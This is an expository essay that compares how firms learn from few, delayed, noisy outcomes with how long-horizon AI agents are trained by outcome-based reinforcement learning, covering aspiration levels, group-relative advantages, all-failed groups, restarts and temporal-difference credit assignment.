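# What firms' learning from few, noisy outcomes implies for training long-horizon AI agents

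## How firms and AI agents learn from results

Organizational learning is the study of how firms and other organizations change what they do in response to experience. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training software adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In both fields, the learner often has very little evidence about what to repeat and what to drop. A firm that buys another company may wait years to find out whether the purchase paid off, and by then many other things will have affected its performance. An AI agent, here a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, may work for hours on a programming task before the finished work passes or fails a test suite.

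Researchers have documented for decades how firms draw the wrong lessons from few, noisy outcomes. How far their findings apply to trained AI agents depends on how similarly firms and agents learn.

### Routines and aspiration levels

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) is the standard review of how firms learn. It builds on earlier researchers' observations that learning in organizations is routine-based, history-dependent and target-oriented.

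A routine is any rule, procedure, convention, strategy or technology through which an organization operates. A bank's routines might include a checklist for examining takeover candidates and a habit of moving every acquired branch onto its own computer system. People in organizations usually choose a procedure that fits the situation and seldom calculate the best choice afresh. Routines outlast the people who devised them, so they preserve what the organization has learned, but they don't preserve the history behind it. A new manager can learn that the bank always replaces an acquired firm's executives within a year without knowing whether the rule is based on twenty cases or one.

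Routines are history-dependent, meaning that they reflect interpretations of the past more than forecasts and change in small steps as results come in. Levitt and March describe two mechanisms. In trial and error, a firm becomes more likely to reuse a routine after meeting a target with it and less likely after missing one. In search, the firm looks through a pool of alternative routines and adopts a better one if it finds one. How hard it looks depends on its record of success and failure. Levitt and March concede that the literature leaves the process underlying trial and error "largely unspecified". In agent training, engineers have to specify every step of the update.

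This kind of learning can work very well. Studies of aircraft production from the 1930s onward found that the direct labour cost of the $n$th airframe followed $C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$, where $C_1$ is the cost of the first and $a$ is a constant. With $a = 0.32$, for example, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour cost of an airframe by about a fifth. But airframe makers had long runs of similar units and a cost figure for each, which firms don't have when they make acquisitions or launch products.

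The target in "target-oriented" is the aspiration level, the level of performance that separates success from failure in the firm's own eyes. Organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so a bank that aims for a 10 percent return may treat 9.8 percent more like 3 percent than like 10.2. Everything then hangs on where the target sits. Richard Cyert and James March proposed a formula for this in 1963, which Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, give as

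$$A_t = a_1 A_{t-1} + a_2 P_{t-1} + a_3 C_{t-1}, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1.$$

The new target $A_t$ is a weighted average of the old target, the firm's recent performance $P$ and the recent performance $C$ of comparable firms. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a bank had a target return of 10 percent and earned 6 percent while its peers earned 9 percent, its new target is 8.6 percent. A 9 percent return now counts as a success, although it would have been a failure a year earlier.

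The formula has some empirical support. The field study *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* replicated an earlier finding from controlled settings that a new target depends on both the old target and the gap between that target and performance. Luo and Shinkle examined sales targets in the pay plans of managers at US listed firms between 2006 and 2016. They found that firms in fast-changing industries gave more weight to their own latest results and their peers' results, and less to the old target.

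How quickly a target adapts also affects what a firm learns. A target that adapts very quickly stays close to current performance, so landing above or below it becomes what Levitt and March call "an almost chance event". With a target that adapts very slowly, a firm can count as successful or unsuccessful for years whatever it does. Both encourage superstitious learning, in which a learner is confident but wrong about how actions and results are linked.

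### Policy, trajectory, reward and update

In agent training, the policy is the closest equivalent to a firm's stock of routines. It is the rule that turns a situation into a next action. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) uses a language model as a policy that maps a problem and the steps taken so far to the next step. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ given $h$, which is everything the model currently has in view. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

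*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for software agents. A task consists of a description and a starting environment, such as a code repository on an isolated virtual machine. At each turn, the model reads its context and produces reasoning and one or more commands. The surrounding software runs the commands and adds their output to the context for the next turn. One complete attempt is called a trajectory. At the end, a grader, usually the task's test suite, returns a reward of 1 or 0. The horizon is the number of actions between the start and that result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the horizon as a property of the task, not of the system attempting it.

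Then comes the policy update. In its simplest form, training changes the parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ runs over attempts and $t$ over the actions within each. The gradient term is the direction in which an action becomes more probable. The factor $A_i$ is the advantage: how much better attempt $i$ did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes every action in the attempt more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes every action less likely. The updated policy makes fresh attempts and the cycle repeats. Nothing in the formula depends on why an attempt passed.

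The batches can be small. In one experiment on a pool of 160 programming tasks, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 tasks per update with five attempts at each, so each update was based on 160 rewards.

### The group-relative advantage

The baseline does for training roughly what the aspiration level does for a firm. Weaver and Tao (2001) record that researchers have also called it the "reference reward". There are several ways to set it. A widely used one comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is

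$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

Take four attempts of which only the first passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. For pass-or-fail rewards with $k$ passes in $N$ attempts the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}(1-\frac{k}{N})}$, which here is 0.433. The passing attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failing attempt gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The other cases work the same way:

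| Passes out of 4 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all four attempts fail, or all four pass, no attempt did better than the group, so the task contributes nothing to the update. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, which training software treats as zero.) In the table, a pass gets +1.73 when the policy succeeds one time in four but only +0.58 when it succeeds three times in four, because the baseline rises with performance. This baseline resembles the target of a firm that puts all the weight in Cyert and March's formula on its current performance. But the group mean requires repeated attempts at the same task, which a firm cannot make. A bank, for example,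 cannot buy the same company four times and compare the results.

In the outcome version of the method, every token (a word fragment the language model writes) gets the same advantage as the attempt it belongs to.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example, and the main *Arctic-SWE* recipe also omits it. The objection is that a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks that are nearly always or nearly never solved. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the example of eight attempts split 7 to 1 to argue that lopsided groups end up with larger advantages than evenly split ones. In that example, this holds only for the lone attempt: a single failure among seven passes gets −2.65, against −1 for a failure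 in an even split. The absolute values of all eight advantages add up to 5.3 for the lopsided group and 8 for the even one. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so dividing shifts weight toward lopsided groups but still leaves them with a smaller total than even ones.

### Outcome-based and process-based feedback

Outcome-based training rewards an agent only for the final result of a task. Process-based feedback instead evaluates the steps or decisions, before or apart from the final result. Uesato and colleagues drew this distinction for language models that solve grade-school maths problems. For the process-based version, they asked people to find the first major mistake in a worked solution. They then treated every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

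Feedback can score every step and still be based on the outcome rather than the process. The same researchers also trained a model to score each step by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. Similarly, a bank's board can judge an acquisition by its return, or a committee can judge how well the bank examined the target and whether the price was reasonable, given what the bank knew at the time.

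### Four difficulties and two running examples

Firms and AI agents both have trouble learning from results that are few, delayed, noisy or confounded. Results are few when there are only a handful relative to the number of decisions the learner has to evaluate. They are delayed when a long time or many further actions separate a decision from its result. They are noisy when luck or faulty measurement makes the recorded result differ from the true quality of the work. They are confounded when other causes, including the learner's own other actions, helped to produce them.

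The running example for firms is a bank that makes about one acquisition a year and sees the result of each three years later. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, studied similar banks. He surveyed the largest US bank holding companies and analysed 167 deals that 29 of them made between 1986 and 1995. His analysis left out each bank's first four deals. Including those, the banks averaged about ten deals each over roughly a decade. They were more active acquirers than the 18 other banks he dropped, which had made too few acquisitions to analyse.

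In ten years the example bank closes ten deals and learns the results of about seven. By the time it learns the first result, it has closed at least two more deals under much the same routines. Each result is also hard to measure, because the acquired firm has no separate accounts once the bank has absorbed it. Zollo therefore measured each deal by the buyer's share price over the following 36 months, compared with a portfolio of companies of similar size and valuation. For a bank that buys once a year, that period also includes the next two acquisitions and anything else that moved its shares.

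The second running example is a software agent that takes 300 actions and receives one pass or fail. That many actions is long but realistic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical agent attempts at between 10 and somewhat over 100 turns, and *SPROUT* describes coding attempts with hundreds of tool calls. The longest attempts are at the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which use 27.2 million tokens on average.

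An AI developer can order more attempts, which a bank cannot do with acquisitions, but the attempts take a lot of machine time for the little information they return. *T1* (2026), a paper on training a large model on command-line tasks, reports that one batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of machine time and that a pass-or-fail reward yields one bit of information per attempt. The project's first training run with such rewards never outperformed the supervised model used for comparison.

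The verdict can also be wrong. *Arctic-SWE* audited 17,861 programming tasks that had already passed a standard validity check. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but incorrect fix earned full reward. Even a correct verdict doesn't show which of the 300 actions mattered. Zhang points out that a bad command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

A rough calculation shows how little training signal a long task can provide. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and any error is fatal. The agent then passes about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). In a group of four attempts, all four fail about 82 percent of the time, and when they do, the 1,200 actions produce no update. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the assumption that any error is fatal is too harsh, but the calculation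 gives the scale.

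## How much a few noisy outcomes can teach

### Comparing two routines

Suppose the example bank can treat an acquired firm's managers in two ways. Deals in which it keeps them succeed 55 percent of the time, and deals in which it replaces them succeed 45 percent of the time. The bank doesn't know these rates. To find out which routine is better, it needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

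deals under each routine, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The $z$ terms depend on how much error the bank will tolerate. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, the first is 1.96. If it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the second is 0.84. Then

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.2475 + 0.2475)}{0.1^2} \approx 390.$$

That makes 780 deals in all, or 780 years at one acquisition a year. Zollo's 167 deals, pooled from 29 banks, are about a fifth of that. The formula also gives a low estimate, because it treats the deals as independent and the two success rates as constant.

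Larger differences take far fewer deals to detect. If the routines succeeded 70 and 30 percent of the time, about 21 deals under each would be enough. Recording the size of each return, rather than just success or failure, helps only if returns are not too noisy. Suppose one routine adds 10 percentage points to a deal's three-year return, while returns vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 50 points. The bank again needs about 390 deals under each routine, because the difference is still a fifth of the standard deviation.

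Seven results are weak evidence, even for a bank that can act on less evidence than a statistician would want. Suppose the bank starts with even odds that its current routine is the better one, which succeeds 55 percent of the time, rather than the worse one, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. Each success multiplies those odds by $0.55/0.45 = 1.22$, and each failure divides them by 1.22. After four successes and three failures, the bank is 55 percent sure that it has the better routine. Even seven successes in a row would make it only 80 percent sure. The worse routine succeeds in most of seven deals 39 percent of the time, so a bank that keeps whatever has mostly worked will often keep the worse routine.

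### When the best result is a lucky one

A firm with few results of its own can look to other firms, but copying the most successful ones can be a mistake. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, used simple simulations to show when. In one, as described by the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds that ended in success or failure. Each player had a skill level and a degree of dependence, meaning how much a success in one round raised the chance of success in the next. The players with the very best scores were less skilled, on average, than those with scores just below theirs.

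This happens because very skilled players are rare, and early luck can't add much to a score that would have been high anyway. Moderately skilled players are common, and those with both a high degree of dependence and a lucky start take many of the top places.

Noise can have the same effect without that snowballing. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model in which the effect is easy to calculate. Half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. The table gives the probability that a firm is skilled, given its performance, when luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and when it follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often.

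| Performance | Skilled, if luck is normal | Skilled, if luck has long tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

A better result is always stronger evidence of skill when luck is normally distributed, but not when luck is long-tailed. In the long-tailed case, a performance of 100 is almost no evidence of skill, because only enormous luck could have produced it and one more unit of skill would hardly change the odds of getting that result.

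Some real data fit this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the Top 20, its next single tended to peak around position 40 to 45. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted result for their next single. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* recounts a study that matched the military test scores of 49,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This is weaker support because a cognitive test misses much of what makes someone good at a job.

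Early success is still useful evidence, provided an organization doesn't overestimate how much it reveals. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2024) models an organization that wants to identify its most able member. Even when performance is almost entirely random, the organization does best by favoring early winners in its final choice.

Agents, like firms, can succeed by luck. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's wrong solutions pass the tests. On a task the agent solves correctly half the time, 99 percent of passes are genuine, but on a task it solves correctly 1 percent of the time, only about half are. Yet rare passes get the largest advantages when training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the advantage of a passing attempt then grows as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so a lone pass among 16 attempts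 gets an advantage of +3.87.

### When every attempt fails

The one bit of information that a pass or fail yields is a maximum, whether the attempt took 3 actions or 300. An attempt yields it only if the two results were equally likely beforehand. Otherwise the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The agent that takes 300 actions and passes about 5 percent of the time yields 0.29 bits per attempt, or about a thousandth of a bit per action. At a pass rate of 1 percent, an attempt yields 0.08 bits. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen and colleagues, found complaints throughout research on long tasks that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

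Group-relative training can't use even all of that, because a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026) works this out for groups of 16 at success rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the formula extends easily to lower ones:

| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that all 16 fail |
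|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.3% |

If an agent makes 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, about 16 of the 1,600 attempts will pass. The attempts at each task form a group, and the passes will be in about 15 groups, nearly always one to a group. The 1,360 attempts in the other 85 groups will all fail and produce no update. A group would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one pass.

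An average success rate can hide how few groups of attempts a model can learn from. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 programming tasks by difficulty for a model with 8 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved 99.4 percent of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5 percent of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2 percent of the 1,771 hard ones, or about 11 percent overall. If every task had that overall rate, about 16 percent of groups of 16 attempts at a task would fail completely. At the separate rates for easy, medium and hard tasks, about 85 percent would fail completely and another 10 percent would pass completely, leaving only about one group in twenty with the mixed results the model can learn from.

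Longer tasks make matters worse very quickly. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, consider a chain of $H$ steps in which the agent must get every step right and does so with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. If the policy doesn't change, the expected number of groups before the first success is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon^H)^K} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^{-H}}{K}.$$

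With groups of eight attempts and a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, an agent needs about 25 groups on average to get its first success on a 50-step task, and about 4,700 on a 100-step task. In practice the wait can be shorter, because success on easier tasks can improve the policy and agents can undo some mistakes. But it still grows exponentially with the number of steps, while doubling the number of attempts per group only about halves it.

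*Selective Rollout* (2026) found that, with groups of eight attempts, about 40 percent of the training batch had zero advantage on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home that the agent explores through text. These attempts also shrink the update, because it averages over the whole batch. If half the attempts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models at different stages of training did worse when a larger share of their problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. That doesn't establish that the missing signal caused the worse performance, since a weaker model fails more often whatever made it weak.

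### Seventy-two tasks on AppWorld

Outcome-based training can nevertheless work well on a small number of tasks. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands through nine simulated consumer apps. A typical errand is to find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends and then pay them. The training set had 72 tasks, made up of three variants of each of 24 scenarios. In each round of training, the agent attempted 40 randomly chosen tasks six times each, for a total of 240 attempts of up to 40 interactions each.

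The share of tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 71.3 percent on the normal test set and from 21.0 to 45.7 percent on a harder one with unfamiliar apps. The final scores come from the version of the agent that did best on a separate validation set. The averages over three training runs were lower, at 66.4 and 41.7 percent, but still far above the starting scores.

Several things helped the model learn from only 72 tasks. Ten rounds of training produced 2,400 attempts, each with its own result, whereas a bank that closed 72 deals would have only 72 results. The model could also already solve most of the tasks some of the time. When the researchers sampled from it at length before training, it solved 87 of the 90 available training tasks at least once. Training therefore mostly had to make existing behaviour more reliable, and few tasks were stuck at a success rate of zero. The reward was also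 more informative than a pass or fail, because it was the fraction of a task's tests that the agent passed. With eight tests, an attempt could earn any of nine rewards.

The agent's new habits also suggest why so few tasks were enough. It looked up documentation about 1.6 times as often as before, gave up after a failed call to an app about a third as often, and used words such as "assuming" about a thirtieth as often on the validation tasks. These habits matter in almost every task, so attempts at all 72 tasks provided evidence about them, whereas only attempts at one task would have provided evidence about a detail that mattered only there. Similarly, a bank should be able to learn more about a checklist it uses in every deal than about how to buy an insurer.

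The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation. The average score on the normal test set over three runs was 59.6 percent with the division and 66.4 percent without it. The researchers suspect that the division lowered the score by giving extra weight to lopsided groups.

### Getting more out of each event

Firms can rarely arrange more attempts, so they try to learn more from the events they have. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the classic account of how organizations turn rare events into lessons. One way is to describe each event in more detail. A bank that makes an acquisition gets only one final return, but long before that arrives, it can see which computer systems failed to merge, which customers left and which employees had warned of trouble. It can also interview people with different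 roles and interests, but ten accounts of one acquisition aren't ten independent results. If the acquisition turned out badly through bad luck, all ten people may attribute the outcome to something else.

Written reflection is the nearest practice for agents. After a failed attempt, an agent reads the record, writes a note about what went wrong and keeps the note in its context when it tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) tested this on ALFWorld, where agents completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. The notes didn't change the model's parameters, so each lesson lasted only as long as its note. Reflection also needs an external check. *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without one. For example, an agent that believes it succeeded can learn from a failed test that it didn't.

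Training software can also get more out of failures in a more mechanical way. When every attempt in a group fails, Yang and colleagues' method compares how much the attempts explored. Each attempt's score is the share of its steps that led to something the agent had not yet seen in that attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. As soon as any attempt earns a reward, the method goes back to using rewards alone. It outperformed several standard methods on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

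### Near-misses and restarts

March, Sproull and Tamuz also describe learning from what they call near-histories, events that almost happened. An airline may go years without a collision but record many near-collisions, and each shows something about how a collision could happen. But the same near-collision is evidence of both danger, because the planes came so close, and safety, because the crew avoided the crash.

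People often take a near-miss as reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager of the lucky mission much like the manager of the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near-misses took more risks with a simulated Mars rover. A bank could be reassured in the same way if rising property prices rescued its worst deal.

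Agents have near-misses of the opposite kind, in which a failure was almost a success. In an example from Hou and colleagues, an agent tried to fix a bug in dask, a Python library for processing data. Its fix passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug, but it scored zero, as did every other attempt in its group.

Hou and colleagues train on such failures by restarting them partway through. When all attempts at a task fail, the training software picks one at random. A stronger language model reads the attempt's record and test results, chooses a point to return to and writes three short alternative continuations. The agent in training then continues from the end of each alternative, trying three times to finish the task. Each alternative's score is the share of its runs that pass, and training makes the higher-scoring alternatives more likely. In the dask example, the stronger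 model went back to just before the agent's first real edit. None of the agent's three runs passed after the first alternative, one passed after the second, and all three passed after the third.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.2 percent before this training, 15.9 percent after ordinary outcome-based training and 25.7 percent after training with restarts. In three other combinations of model and benchmark, restarts beat ordinary training by between 2.8 and 9.1 points. Some of the gain came from knowledge that the agent lacked and the stronger model supplied. When the agent trained first on the stronger model's complete solutions and then on outcomes, it reached 24.4 percent. Even with the stronger model's help, only 31 percent of attempts to rescue a failed task produced at least one passing run.

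Restarts also have a small-sample problem. If an alternative has a true success rate of one in three, all three runs after it will fail about 30 percent of the time, and the method will discard it. More runs would give a better estimate but use more compute.

It is also hard to tell which failures were near-misses. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) proposes giving credit to promising early parts of failed attempts, which assumes that training software can recognize them. Yang and colleagues tested a related assumption by resuming failed attempts from where they had ended, to see whether those that had explored more were closer to success. The difference was small and not statistically significant. Their method may still help by making the agent try more things, but its score doesn't measure how close an attempt came, since an agent can search every room in a house and still end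 up in the wrong room with the wrong object.

In addition to near-histories, firms use scenarios, exercises and simulations to construct hypothetical histories, which are events that could have happened under other plausible conditions. A bank can ask how its last acquisition would have gone in a recession, but the answer will depend on what its staff already believe about recessions, so the exercise may only make them more confident in those beliefs. The bank cannot restart the acquisition from halfway through to see how it ends, but developers training an agent can run alternative histories. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this for hard reasoning problems by giving the model the first part of a known solution and letting it finish. Giving it more of the solution makes the problem easier, so the software can adjust the amount until the model succeeds about half the time, which is when a group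 of attempts provides the most signal.

### Learning from one's own failures and other people's

Organizations can also enlarge a small sample by using the experience of others. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied how the earlier successes and failures of organizations that launch rockets into orbit were each related to their later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

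KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found a different pattern among individual surgeons, who learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. They learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. The study used ten years of data on 71 cardiac surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures with a new technology. KC, Staats and Gino explain the pattern by saying that surgeons can blame their own bad results on circumstances and a colleague's on the colleague.

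The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A failed launch is expensive and public, and investigators usually examine it in detail, so it is hard to dismiss. An individual surgeon can dismiss a failure more easily. However, both studies were observational, and neither could assign successes and failures at random.

Excuses of this kind don't affect a policy update, because it doesn't depend on why an attempt failed. The update also uses every copy's attempts, so one copy's failure changes the parameters that all the others will use. But copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, and when they do, the group's attempts provide no training signal.

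Another model's successes can fill that gap, but training on more of them doesn't always help. Hou and colleagues compared two versions of their method in which the stronger model wrote short corrections and also finished the tasks. The agent solved 26.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified when it trained only on the corrections, and 22.3 percent when it also trained on the stronger model's successful endings. The researchers tentatively suggest that these longer passages took the agent through situations it would seldom reach by itself.

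## Assigning credit when results come late

Delay makes learning harder even when results are measured accurately. If the example bank could measure each acquisition's return perfectly, it would know after three years that a deal had earned 12 percent a year, but not whether to credit the choice of target, the price or the way it merged the two branch networks. Credit assignment is the task of dividing a result among the actions that led to it.

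Useful actions can also look bad at the time. *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) describes a laboratory game in which two players exchange cards to get a particular card into a target area. The rules forbid some exchanges, so the players sometimes have to move the card away from the target first. A player who judged each move by whether it brought the card closer would learn to avoid these necessary moves.

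### Passing value back from the goal

Denrell and colleagues built a simulated organization that has to learn a sequence of actions, as in a maze, with a reward only at the end. Each of the 1,024 positions is a string of ten digits, all zeros or ones. In each period the organization can flip one digit or stay where it is. Only the string of ten ones gives a reward, and the organization can't tell whether a move has brought it closer. Once it finds the reward, it starts again from a random position but keeps its beliefs. Each position can stand for an employee who receives the work in that condition, does one thing to it and hands it on.

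The organization's beliefs are estimates $Q(s,a)$ of how valuable it is to take action $a$ in position $s$. They all start at zero. The organization takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random among ties, and then updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $R$ is any reward the organization received, $s'$ is the new position, $\alpha$ sets how fast estimates change and $\gamma$ discounts future value. The bracket is the gap between what the organization expects now and what it expected one move earlier, which is why the method is called temporal-difference learning. Arthur Samuel used the idea in a checkers program in 1959. With this method, a move can gain value without any reward if it leads to a position the organization already believes is valuable.

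Take a task of three steps with a reward of 1 after the third, and let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the learner makes the same three moves every time, its estimates develop like this:

| After attempt | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

On the first attempt, only the third step leads to a reward, so only its estimate rises, to half of 1, or 0.50. On the second attempt, the second step's estimate rises by $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.225$, because that step leads to a position whose best estimate is now 0.50. The first step's estimate doesn't rise until the third attempt. Credit moves back one step per attempt, so with this rule the first of 300 actions would get none until the 300th success along the same path.

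The simulations compared this learner, which had $\gamma = 0.9$, with one that had $\gamma = 0$ and learned only from the reward. After 100 searches, the learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ took about 22 periods to find the goal, and the one with $\gamma = 0$ took about 192. Because no value passed back to earlier steps, the learner with $\gamma = 0$ had learned which move to make only when it was one flip from the goal, and it moved at random everywhere else. In a test that started all ten flips from the goal, the learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ took 32 periods on average, and the other took nearly 200.

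Even after 100 searches, its knowledge was patchy, and it usually made some random moves before reaching a position it knew something about. From there, 92 percent of its informed moves brought it closer to the goal. Denrell and colleagues compare such partial knowledge to the clicks of a faulty safe, an example from Herbert Simon. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has $100^{10}$ combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs only about 500 tries. Similarly, a bank that can recognize a well-prepared integration plan has something to aim for long before it sees a return.

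Crediting more of the path at once moved value back faster in the simulation, but it led to worse performance in the long run. The organization that credited the last 30 moves improved much faster at first but then levelled off, and the one that credited only one move back eventually overtook it. The first successful search took more than 1,000 periods on average and was mostly a random walk, so its last 30 moves included many that led nowhere. Crediting all 30 turned the walk into a routine, which is a form of superstitious learning. An organization that needs a workable routine soon may still prefer the quicker method.

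The value of knowing one step also depends on whether anyone knows the next. Denrell and colleagues simulated staff turnover by resetting some positions' estimates to zero. Resetting positions close to the goal did the most damage, because nearly every route passes through them. Turnover helped slightly in the long run when the organization had extended credit 50 moves back and was stuck with a poor routine. But replacing a tenth of the staff first raised the search time about tenfold, to more than 300 periods, and the later gain was only a few periods.

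All of this relies on the simulated organization returning to positions it can recognize, in a world that doesn't change. A bank never faces exactly the same half-finished acquisition twice, so it has to decide which past deals resemble the present one. The model omits this problem and also omits smaller rewards along the way, which can lead a learner to settle for less than it could have earned.

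### When investments take time to pay

Firms usually get some results along the way, but these can be misleading. Training a deal team costs money this year and improves acquisitions some years later, because skills and other resources take time to build. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) models an organization that chooses among three actions in each period. In the basic version, the best plan is to take one action for $K$ periods, earning nothing, and then a different action that earns 1, roughly like investing for $K$ periods and then collecting the return. The organization learns by the same temporal-difference rule, with its last $K$ actions as its position.

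The time it took to settle on a plan grew exponentially with the delay. On the curve Rahmandad fitted to the simulations, each additional period of delay multiplied that time by about 2.6. One reason is that longer delays create more histories to learn about. With a delay of four periods, there are 81 possible histories and 243 estimates.

Organizations also tended to settle on the wrong plan. Of ten randomly chosen runs with a delay of four, only one settled on the best plan, although all ten organizations faced the same problem and learned in the same way. A five-step plan gains value only if the organization completes the whole sequence several times, and experimenting at any step interrupts it. Meanwhile, an inferior plan that happened to succeed early looks better each time the organization repeats it.

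More patience mostly solved the problem. When the organizations spent the first 60 percent of their time trying known actions with equal probability, 96 percent found the best plan at a delay of four, and 84 percent at a delay of six. But those runs lasted 4,000 and 24,000 periods, respectively. For a firm that makes one such decision a quarter, 4,000 periods is a thousand years. A training run can include that many trials if each is short and takes little compute.

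Prior knowledge can help people learn from fewer trials, but only if it is correct. In two experiments reported in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023), participants ran a simulated service firm. Those who were managers in real life trusted their prior beliefs more than the others did, and they did worse when the firm worked differently from what those beliefs implied.

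### Working harder and the capability trap

Delay does the most harm when an action helps at first but hurts later. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines this problem in a division of a US carmaker that designed and made electronic components. It compares two improvement programmes under the same executive, using 64 interviews, company records and observation. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other was meant to speed up product development, but missed most of its objectives.

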